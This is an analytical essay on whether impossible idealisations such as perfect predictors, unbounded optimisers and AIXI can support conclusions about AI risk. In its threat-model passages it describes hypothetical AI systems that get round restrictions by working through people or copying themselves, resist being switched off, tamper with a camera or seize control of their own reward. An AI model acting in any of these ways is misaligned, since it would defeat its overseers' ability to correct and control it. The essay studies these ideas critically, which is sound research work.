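# Perfect predictors and unbounded optimisers in AI risk arguments: what kind of possibility should they have to meet?

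## What is being assumed, and the kinds of possibility it might have to meet

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason about machines that nobody could build, such as a device that predicts every choice correctly or an agent with unlimited computing power. Such reasoning starts from an *idealised stipulation*, an assumption made for the sake of argument that gives an agent or device a perfect or unlimited ability. This is a normal way to reason, and economists do much the same when they model buyers and sellers as perfectly rational. But it isn't obvious how close to reality such an assumption has to be to support a conclusion about actual AI.

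Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out a short argument that raises this question. People cannot write down their values without error, because notions such as happiness or being alive are very hard to express in terms of basic physics. A flawed goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as raw material. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them. Restrictions won't help against a powerful enough agent, because it can work through people, build copies of itself, break the restriction, or do something its designers never thought of. The conclusion is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the economic observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make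 it a target. They take no side on whether it is true.

The argument depends on the phrase "to the extreme". It assumes agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and a critic can answer that no such agent can exist. The Technium's older essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* puts this most plainly: "no computer has infinite memory or time". The essay is disputing the idea that any computer could emulate human thought, but the remark applies here too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further and argues that even a machine with general intelligence like a person's is impossible. One can also deny unlimited power without being a sceptic about AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, yet they insist that a superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms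 large groups of human experts at nearly everything, would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the time that real experiments take would still limit it.

Kovarik and colleagues reply, in effect, that this does not matter. They remain agnostic about whether such agents are realistic, and the weak version concerns only what happens in the limit. They leave the question of how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster to a "quantitative version" of the law, and they treat whether the disaster will actually happen as a third question. On their account, someone sceptical of AI risk overall could still accept the weak version.

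So the critic and the authors can both be right, and the question of whether to worry remains open. The impossibility of unlimited power doesn't settle it in the critic's favour, either. Every finite machine falls infinitely short of an unlimited one, but some finite amount of power might still be enough to get round a restriction. Genewein and colleagues concede something close to this when they say it is not easy to tell from their list of limits whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, lies within a superintelligence's reach.

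In other cases, it does not matter that the imagined device is impossible. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants his mother out of a burning building and specifies, as best he can, that she should get far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. In May 2024 the author added a note stressing that the story is about how complicated human values are, not about what an AI can or can't do. The device resets time only so that the wish can be taken literally, and the wish would be just as badly put if the device were slow and weak. The extinction argument, by contrast, depends heavily on the agent's power, so it is fair to ask whether anything could have it.

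### Four stipulations

The extinction argument uses an *unbounded optimiser*, an agent that finds the best available action with no limit on computation. The claim that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power also relies on such an agent, since its mathematics concerns the *optimal policy*, the rule of action that earns the highest expected reward in a given environment. But every actual AI system is a *bounded agent*, with finite computation, memory and time.

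An agent could have unlimited computation without unlimited knowledge, though the two are easily confused. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe a perfectly rational agent as one that at every instant maximises its expected utility given the information it has, which does not require omniscience. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), extra computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess or theorem proving, but brings diminishing returns in the open-ended world, where someone has to collect good data with instruments and other people's help. Critics therefore have a second objection, since they could grant the unlimited computer and still doubt that it would know enough to outwit everyone.

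A *perfect predictor* is a device whose prediction of an agent's choice is always correct. Decision theorists know it from Newcomb's problem. It also comes up in arguments about AI risk, when people suppose that advanced systems could read one another's code, predict one another's moves, and so strike bargains or make threats that humans could not.

A *perfect overseer* is a person or system that always judges correctly whether an AI's action is acceptable. It tends to appear in arguments that an AI is safe if it defers to its overseer and shuts down on request. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that people could be perfect overseers. A strong optimiser can push the world into conditions where human judgement is no longer trustworthy, and a system that copied human judgement exactly would have the same weakness.

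A *flawless self-model* is an agent's complete and correct representation of its own reasoning and future choices. Arguments about self-improving AI rely on it when their premises include a machine that could rewrite its own code and be certain the new version would keep the old goals.

### The ladder of possibility

"No such thing can exist" may mean that the description contradicts itself, or only that nobody could afford the hardware. From the easiest demand to meet to the hardest, the stipulated thing might have to be free of contradiction; computable, meaning that some program could do the job given enough time and memory; consistent with the laws of physics; or feasible, meaning that people could build it with resources they could have. *Idealised possibility* requires only freedom from contradiction, and *physical realisability* requires both computability and consistency with the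 laws of physics.

A program that decides whether any program halts fails even the easiest demand. Suppose there were such a program, H, which always answered correctly whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D then runs for ever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, it makes H's answer about it false, whatever that answer is, so H cannot exist. The proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, doesn't depend on speed or memory, so a bigger computer would make no difference. It does depend on H being a program, and mathematicians reason without trouble about an "oracle" that is not a program and answers every halting question about ordinary programs.

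Solomonoff prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is free of contradiction but not computable. It guesses the next item in a sequence by consulting every program that could have produced the sequence so far, and it trusts short programs more than long ones. In symbols, a string of bits x gets the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out any that merely extend a program already in the sum) and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / M(x). All of this has a definite meaning, and Genewein and colleagues report that no method makes fewer prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments. But to work out the sum exactly, one would have to know which programs will ever get round to printing x, and that is the halting problem again. A computer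 can creep up on M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, without ever being able to tell how far it still has to go.

Perfect chess by exhaustive search is computable. The rules guarantee that games end if players claim the draws open to them, so a program could follow every line of play to its finish and pick an optimal move. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games. The physical limits that Genewein and colleagues list include Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, which is roughly 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would need about 10^45 seconds to search all the games, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Russell and Subramanian call such a program "calculatively rational" because it would choose the right move, but far too late to play it. The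 difficulty comes from the method as much as from the task, however. Chess has only around 10^45 legal positions, and a program that stored its verdict on each one, so that it never had to examine a position twice, would need vastly less computation, although still far more than anyone could supply.

An ordinary chess engine meets every standard of possibility, since people have built one. It searches a small part of the game tree and estimates the rest. It beats every human player but still makes mistakes.

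The order of the ladder assumes that a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Without this assumption, physics might allow something that no program could do. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption a widely accepted conjecture and mention the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter. *Why machines will still not rule the world* also dissents, in a way. Its opponents argue that brains are physical, that physical systems are computable, and that a computer could therefore in principle do whatever a brain does. It replies that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems in question. If that is right, human intelligence is something that plainly exists but that no program can reproduce.

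### What the argument claims

The kind of possibility an assumption must meet depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Some arguments claim only that a system is possible, for instance that a highly capable machine could have a harmful goal. Such a claim is false if the description of the system contradicts itself. If the system is uncomputable, whether the claim fails depends on which sense of "possible" the author meant, and authors don't always specify this.

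An argument may instead claim that no system can do a certain thing. Imagining an impossible machine often helps here, because whatever it can't do, weaker machines can't do either. For example, if no program can decide the halting problem even with unlimited time and memory, no program on a laptop can. Not every claim of this form has such a proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into premises. One is that a system which modifies itself can always store parts of its code elsewhere, out of reach of any guarantee, and this at least has the form of an impossibility argument. Another is that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely, which is a track record. A third is a prediction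 that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. An impossibility claim that depends on the last two is much less secure than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests.

Other claims set a requirement for a design. An engineer might require an AI to remain safe however capable it becomes, and this could be sensible even if no AI ever becomes capable enough to test the design fully. It makes less sense to require the design itself to do something impossible. Russell and Subramanian object to perfect rationality as a goal for AI research for this reason. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no agent in a non-trivial environment can be perfectly rational. They would instead aim for the program that does best on the machine that has to run it.

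Finally, an argument may be a *forecast*, a claim about what AI systems will probably do. A forecast has to meet the strictest standard, because the systems must be feasible and people must be likely to build them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for an existential risk from power-seeking AI falls short of this standard. The case relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources. Thorstad argues that it needs a strong version of the thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking. A theorem about ideal agents can be correct without showing what the systems that companies train will do.

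Much of the dispute over idealised stipulations is about which standard applies to which of these claims. A critic who answers the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law with "no computer has infinite memory" judges a claim about a limit by the standard for a forecast. Someone who accepts the weak version and concludes that extinction is likely makes the opposite mistake, judging a forecast by the standard for a claim about a limit. Authors seldom put the question in these terms, so the four positions below are based partly on what people say and partly on how they argue.

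The most permissive view requires only coherence, and holds that a model of an impossible agent can teach us about possible ones. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes this view when it argues that AIXI, an uncomputable agent that plans with Solomonoff prediction, is suitable for modelling advanced AI because large neural networks have a similar bias towards simplicity. Others hold that only physically realisable systems count, and that conclusions about any other system are empty. A third group holds that a safe system should be designed to withstand the impossible threat, whether or not it ever arrives. A fourth position allows any idealisation but requires the conclusion to hold approximately in cases close to the ideal one. This requirement has no settled name, so it is called the *approximation test* here.

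## The view that a coherent idealisation is enough

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside, but he based this partly on an argument that no machine could ever play chess. Poe reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do algebra because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from another and the opponent may do anything, so he thought a device made of gears would have no way to choose a move.

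Claude Shannon's exhaustive search of 1950 answers Poe by showing that a deterministic machine can handle a choice of moves by going through them all. The program marks the position at the end of each line of play as a win, a draw or a loss, and works backwards on the assumption that both players choose what is best for them. Shannon also sketched a program that needs less computation, because it stops after a few moves and scores the positions by rules of thumb such as counting the pieces. Getting from there to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took 47 years and several more ideas. One of those ideas, alpha-beta pruning, abandons a line of play once a single good reply has ruled it out, which gives the same answer as Shannon's search with less computation.

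Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, uses this story to defend what he calls *unbounded analysis*, which means working out how a program would behave, or what it could solve, with unlimited computing power. He holds that anyone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand what the problem requires. Shannon could say how to solve chess that way, though he couldn't have built Deep Blue, while Poe couldn't. On this view, it doesn't matter that the imagined computer is impossible, because nobody intends to run the program.

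The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, chose its research problems this way. In a 2015 account of its approach, MIRI divided the open problems of AI into those that people can solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. Answering questions about pictures was in the first group. If an indestructible box showed a picture, asked questions about it and scored the answers, a program with enough computing power could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It could then discard the hypotheses that don't fit what has happened so far and give the answers that the rest predict will score highest, without examining how any hypothesis works.

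Filling the universe with diamond is harder, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. To count carbon atoms, the machine has to find them in its own model of the world and keep finding them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller things. MIRI said that nobody knew how to write such a program, and a bigger computer would not help.

One objection is that people often make things work before they understand them. Engineers can train a neural network to do a task that none of them could write down as a program, so they might one day build a diamond-making machine, or a safe AI, without having solved the problem in principle. MIRI accepts that trial and error has produced many useful applications, but it worries that such a system may work for reasons nobody expected. It cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection,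 to design an oscillating circuit. One of the circuits turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI argues that testing alone could not rule out such surprises in an AI more intelligent than its designers. This is a good reason to want a solution in principle, but it doesn't show that success requires one.

### From unlimited to limited resources

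The principle is about understanding, but people who reason this way also conclude that a problem that is impossible to solve with unlimited resources is impossible to solve with limited ones.

1. Suppose that some program solves the problem on an ordinary computer.
2. An unlimited computer could run the same program and leave the rest of its power unused.
3. So the unlimited computer could solve the problem too.
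4. Therefore, if no program solves the problem on an unlimited computer, no program solves it on an ordinary one.

This is valid as long as the problem stays the same, which means the extra resources must go to the solver alone and must not make the problem harder. Chess meets this condition because the board stays the same however large the computer is. Sending a secret message doesn't meet it if the eavesdropper also gets the extra power, because an unlimited computer could break the public-key encryption that can protect messages today.

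In arguments about AI risk, it is easy to confuse the solver with the machine. Suppose that designers want a machine that earns high scores from MIRI's box by answering questions, and that the box can now be broken. A weak learning program may never find out how to open the box, in which case the design works. A program that searches all possible plans will probably find that the best plan is to break the box open and fix the score at its maximum. The designers are the solvers here, but the machine they are trying to control has the extra power. So even if nobody can make an unbounded optimiser behave well, someone may still be able to make a weaker machine do so.

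An unlimited computer could run the weak program and leave its other power idle, which is all that the argument above needs. But such a computer isn't an unbounded optimiser, which by definition finds the best available action. The argument therefore carries over only results about what an unlimited computer *could* do, while most of the worrying claims about AI concern what an agent that uses all of its power *would* do.

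MIRI has also used a looser form of the inference. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's recent papers. One reviewer doubted that a problem about how logical agents can trust their own reasoning mattered much, because real AI systems would rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work too well either.

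This reply is weaker than the argument in four steps, since it assumes that the heuristics approximate the ideal method and share its faults. People trust their own reasoning most of the time, although nobody has a satisfactory theory of how they ought to do it. Soares grants this, and says that one aim of the research is to turn such intuitions into mathematics. He doesn't claim that any of it will be practical soon. When another reviewer complained that an algorithm that goes through all proofs takes exponential time, he answered that in this context "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", and that this is progress because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning aren't computable at all.

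### AIXI

The best-known product of this way of thinking is AIXI, an agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from the observation that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has said precisely enough what driving requires. Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of the general problem, together with a solution that ignores how much computation it needs.

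AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It does not know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weighted by length as in Solomonoff prediction. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

p* = argmax_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q).

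A policy p is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and "argmax" picks the policy that makes the sum largest. The sum runs over the programs q that reproduce everything the agent has experienced so far, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect, from now until a chosen horizon, if q were the true environment. AIXI takes the first action that p* gives, discards the programs that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats the calculation.

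Suppose that only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight. Under the short program, pressing a lever brings a reward of 1 and pulling it brings nothing. Under the long program, pressing brings nothing and pulling brings 3. Pressing therefore scores 4 and pulling scores 3, so AIXI presses. It would pull if the reward under the long program were 5.

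Hutter claims that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, where "unbiased" means that it starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings. No other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in any particular environment. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns against riding in a car that AIXI drives, because AIXI would have to learn about roads, while Google's car system starts with that knowledge. Some mistakes also leave no chance to learn. Hutter imagines two environments in which the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent misery, and the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. An agent that has just arrived can't work out which environment it is in, however much computation it has.

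AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff prediction. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and adds that it is limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled.

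This turned out to be too generous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One problem is that two actions may have exactly the same value. A computer can keep refining its estimates of the two values, but it can never rule out that a difference will appear later, so its choice may switch back and forth for ever. Another problem is that the original definition of value over an infinite future assumes that the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter repaired both by letting the agent settle for an action within a small margin ε of the best and by changing the definition of value. The repaired agent is limit-computable, though still not computable.

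They did this because they think an ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit-computable, or it would be "useless to guide practical research". That requirement is stricter than coherence, and they hold it even though they are happy to work with impossible agents.

Hutter had also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length l that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. To prevent a program from being chosen because it overestimates its reward, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate. In each cycle it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the length and time limits that has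 a short enough proof that it never overestimates. The theorem doesn't cover programs without such a proof, some of which could be excellent.

AIXItl is computable, but at any interesting size, running it is as infeasible as searching every game of chess. It takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301, far more than Shannon's 10^120 games of chess. Checking the proofs takes even longer, though AIXItl has to do it only once. Hutter thinks that people could, at best, run AIXItl directly for toy problems.

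### An existence proof for strange goals

Philosophers have mainly used AIXI to support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that, with some caveats, an artificial mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. An opponent might think that a sufficiently intelligent being would be bound to recognise and pursue what is good.

The argument from AIXI uses Hibbard's description of an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every history of actions and observations. AIXI is the special case in which the number is the latest reward. Someone could substitute a different function, such as one that counts the prime numbers the agent has printed, and keep the rest of the formula. The new agent predicts as well as AIXI and searches as thoroughly, but has a different goal. Nearly any function will do, so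 equally capable agents can have many different goals, most of which have nothing to do with morality.

If the opponent claims that intelligence implies good goals as a matter of logic, a single coherent counterexample refutes the claim, so AIXI will do even though it can't exist. But the opponent can retreat to the claim that every intelligent agent that could really exist has good goals, and AIXI is not a counterexample to that. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) seems to anticipate this retreat. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and gives both impractical agents like AIXI and physically possible ones as examples. It then argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build,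 directly or indirectly. AIXI supports only the first of these steps.

MIRI's diamond problem also exposes a gap in what AIXI proves. A utility function over histories can only describe goals about what the agent does and observes. If its designers want it to make diamonds and define success as its camera showing diamonds, it may do better by tampering with the camera. The original AIXI, which maximises reward, has the same difficulty. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) concludes that nobody can make it solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually takes control of its own reward. Hutter considered this in 2003 and expected AIXI to resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs. Either way, AIXI doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent could care about diamonds themselves. People are better evidence for goals about the outside world, since some very intelligent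 people have wanted very odd things.

Even a flawless proof that intelligent agents with harmful goals are possible would not establish how likely they are. The same construction also gives intelligent agents with kind goals. Judging which are more likely requires knowing how people will build AI systems and what goals those methods tend to produce, and the formula for AIXI contains no information about either.

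Müller and Cannon (2021) object to how others have used the orthogonality thesis. In their view, the standard argument for existential risk needs one notion of intelligence, a general one, to make superintelligence plausible, and another, skill at achieving given goals, to make the thesis true. If the argument uses a single notion throughout, they say, at least one of its premises is false. AIXI still works as a counterexample, since it plainly has the second kind of intelligence. But a philosopher who thinks that real intelligence includes the ability to reconsider one's goals will not accept that AIXI has it, and a theorem about expected reward can't settle that dispute.

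### Rules against cheating

If authors may assume impossible machines, they could assume away anything. Yudkowsky therefore sets two rules for unbounded analysis. The solution must be specific enough to write as a program that would run on a large enough computer. The assumption of unlimited computing power must also not remove the difficulty the author set out to study.

A chess theorist who broke the rule about programs might define the perfect player as one that always makes the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", represented by a Greek letter. The notation would make the theory look formal, but a programmer couldn't implement it because it includes no way to compute ideal goodness. Shannon's search follows the rule because every step is a definite operation.

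AIXI passes too, but only because its formula keeps the agent separate from its environment, so nothing the agent does can alter its own workings. The formula cannot represent the agent dropping an anvil on its own computer, for example. A theorist could add a term for the value of the agent's effects on its own hardware. But until someone explains how to calculate that term, it is only a symbol for an unknown quantity, and the theorist no longer has a solution even for an unlimited computer.

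An assumption can be perfectly clear and still remove the difficulty it was meant to help with. Suppose an AI wants to build an improved successor and needs to be confident that the successor will keep its goals. A theorist might assume that the AI can simulate its successor exactly, see everything it would do, and approve it if the results are good. This doesn't help, because the AI has to be larger than the successor to simulate it exactly. It could then only approve something weaker than itself, when the problem was how to trust something at least as capable.

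In such a case, Yudkowsky advises turning the complaint into a new requirement. Here the AI must be able to approve a successor by reasoning in general terms about the successor's design, without knowing each action it will take. An AI that searches for proofs about its successor would meet the requirement, although it runs into Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs. Yudkowsky regards this as a better model because nobody knew how to make it work. He also suggests treating it as a warning sign if the paper was too easy to write.

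The method is pointless where people aren't confused about the problem. If somebody published a way to use infinite computing power to steer a robotic car across a flat surface, it would be fair to reply that self-driving cars already exist.

### What the standard permits and forbids

Someone who holds this view can use an impossible agent to refute a claim that two things must go together, or to show that a problem isn't due only to a lack of computing power. They can also infer that an ordinary computer will fail where an unlimited one does, provided that only the solver got the extra power. Kovarik and colleagues stay within these limits when they ask what happens as optimisation grows without bound.

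Successes don't carry over in the same way. Shannon's exhaustive search works only on an unlimited computer. Yudkowsky makes the same point about off switches in remarks that Soares published with his own replies. Yudkowsky says people first have to see that an AI might resist being switched off and that preventing this is an open problem. Then they can look for a solution that works with unlimited computing power. He expects one that works with real machine learning to come "much later". A proof that some unbounded agent would be safe is therefore not a safety case for any machine that a company could run. Similarly, AIXI would probably seize control of its own reward, but predicting the same of the next generation of AI systems requires further evidence that they resemble AIXI in the relevant ways.

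The rule about writing a program would exclude one common use of the perfect overseer, though nobody seems to have applied it there. Suppose someone argues that an AI would be safe if it deferred to an overseer who always judges correctly. If the hard part is saying what a correct judgement is, they have only named the answer, as the chess theorist did with ideal goodness.

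## The view that only physically realisable systems count

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks AIXI tells us very little about intelligence. In an online exchange with Alex Turner, who was proving theorems about whether optimal agents seek power, he called AIXI brute-force search. He considers brute-force search completely different from intelligence, although the two look the same when computing power is infinite. On this view, AIXI is not a simplified model of an intelligent machine.

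Ngo argued that safety researchers shouldn't think about optimal policies at all. His first example was a human who follows the optimal policy for leaving as many descendants as possible. Such a person would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do. He also said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, yet could be confident that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, would not take over the world.

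Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, so it is worth knowing what that policy does. But the proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every situation, and Turner admitted that nobody uses such algorithms for serious work. Ngo added that almost none of the proofs hold for systems like neural networks, which have to generalise from one situation to another.

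Turner then compared Ngo to someone who is told how a spherical cow rolls downhill and objects that real cows aren't spheres. Turner thought it better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter. Ngo answered that this model was more like a cow of infinite weight, which wouldn't roll down the hill but would swallow it like a black hole. Some simplifications leave the main prediction roughly right and others change it, and Ngo thought Turner had given no reason to think his was the first kind.

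Turner had a better argument. He could predict that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves, even though he couldn't predict how Kasparov would open the game. Similarly, if people can see that an agent would achieve most goals better by staying switched on, a superintelligent agent will see it too, even if it is far from optimal. This argument is plausible, but it depends much less on optimality than on whether the agent has a goal that staying switched on would serve, and Ngo had doubts about that too. For all anyone knew, training on a reward might tend to produce agents that follow rules and don't plan ahead.

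Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that not listening to him had been a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for the goals an agent uses in its own planning. Because Turner had worked closely on optimal policies, his change of mind is a good reason to be wary of them, but it doesn't show that every model of an impossible agent is misleading.

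### Blockhead

Ngo compared these models to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Blockhead passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Its programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour and store the ones in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

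Blockhead is a hypothetical machine that talks like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies. Block uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to defend the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, including situations that never arise, and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent.

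Ngo argues that most people in his field would laugh at anyone who used Blockhead to learn about intelligence, yet they use AIXI and optimal policies in much the same way. An optimal policy written as a table is a "cheat sheet", as he put it, and having the answers is different from being good at the task.

A few sentences of conversation are enough to make the lookup table physically impossible. Suppose that each character of a sensible conversation adds only one bit of real choice. A 500-character conversation could then go in 2^500 ways, or about 10^150. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites an upper limit of roughly 10^122 bits for any process that anyone could observe. So any real machine that holds a conversation must do it some other way. Aaronson describes an argument that a compact program could pass the Turing test only if it had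 concepts and could learn and reason. He finds this argument very interesting but doesn't commit to the view that compactness is what makes a program a mind.

Aaronson also gives an example of how different the two methods can be. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot go into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. He reports that the standard programs of the time, given the problem in logical notation, tried one arrangement after another. There are 1000^1001, or 10^3003, ways to assign the pigeons to holes. With unlimited computing power, such a program would give the same answer as the person, but watching it would teach us nothing about how the person did it.

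Ngo's complaint can apply even to systems that could be built. A table of perfect moves for noughts and crosses has only a few thousand entries, so someone could print it, and a player who copied moves from it would still have no skill. Size matters because nobody can have such a table for conversation or most other tasks, so real machines must use shortcuts, which fail in ways that tables don't. If we already know that a machine behaves dangerously, it is dangerous however it works inside, but the purpose of the model was to predict how the machine would behave.

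### The best program for a real machine

Russell and Subramanian give the name *bounded optimality* to their alternative to perfect rationality, which is to run the program that does best on the available machine. In symbols, that program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L(M),

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V(l, M, E) is the value of what happens when M runs l in E.

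Russell and Subramanian give the example of an automated mail sorter. Suppose a letter reaches the end of the belt in two seconds. One program reads 80 per cent of addresses correctly and takes one second, while another reads 95 per cent correctly but takes three. The second program always finishes too late, so the first is better for this machine. A perfectly rational sorter would read as well as its camera allowed and take no time. No program can do that, which is why Russell and Subramanian call the older ideal of perfect rationality unsatisfiable.

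One repair, called *metalevel rationality*, is to let the agent decide how long to think about each letter. But that decision also takes time, which starts a regress, and it is often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it compares whole programs. A program that always thinks for one second may be the best one even if it handles some letters badly. Since the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them must be the best, so the ideal can always be met.

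Russell and Subramanian show how to construct the best program for a simple class of machines, and they define a weaker property for more complicated ones. Nobody knows how to find the best program for a modern data centre. Assuming that a company's AI system is bounded-optimal therefore still idealises it, although such a system could exist.

Defenders of this view mention a result from game theory that is probably the best evidence that reasoning about unbounded agents can mislead us about real ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Perfectly rational players will betray each other in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in round 99 either, and the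 same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For unbounded players, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

Now suppose that each player is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. If this number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which the players cooperate nearly all the time. The simplest case is a machine with fewer states than there are rounds, which can't count down to the last round and so can't plan to betray in it. The theorem shows only that limited players can cooperate in equilibrium, because constant betrayal is still an equilibrium too. But someone who studied only unbounded players would conclude that limited players couldn't cooperate.

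Russell and Subramanian also suspect that designs which eventually find the right answer are poor starting points for designs that have to find a good one in time, though they say they haven't proved this. If they're right, it would be a mistake to start with AIXI and try to speed it up.

### How much a kilogram can compute

A computer works by changing from one state to another, and its energy limits how fast it can change. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to reach a state that can be reliably distinguished from the first, where ħ is a very small constant of nature. A computer can therefore carry out at most 2E/πħ operations per second. A kilogram of matter can supply at most about 9 × 10^16 joules, if its entire mass is converted to energy according to E = mc². The physicist Seth Lloyd calculates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*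 that this much energy allows at most 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, got his figure of 10^120 games from two averages. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves. Shannon remarked that a machine that checked a million games per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. In fact it would need about 10^106. If Lloyd's kilogram could check a whole game in a single operation, it would need

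10^120 ÷ (5.4 × 10^50) ≈ 1.8 × 10^69 seconds,

or about 6 × 10^61 years. A bigger computer would help, but it would have to be enormous. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began. A computer made of everything there is, running since the beginning of time, might just about have finished.

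*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* suggests treating limits of this kind as constraints on all of physics, not only on computers. Someone who accepts that has a principled reason to ignore AIXI, because an account of what the universe contains would not include a calculation too large for the universe to carry out.

Shannon also considered storing the correct move for each of about 10^43 positions in a "dictionary". He called this equally impractical, but it is closer to being physically possible. A choice among 30 moves takes five bits, so the dictionary would fill about 5 × 10^43 bits. According to Lloyd (1999), in *Physical limits to computation*, a kilogram of matter in a litre of space can store about 2 × 10^31 bits. The dictionary would then need some 2 × 10^12 kilograms, roughly the mass of a cubic kilometre of rock. Lloyd's computer would have to run at almost 600 million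 degrees, and he warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. Still, physics doesn't clearly forbid a perfect chess player, even though people have no prospect of building one.

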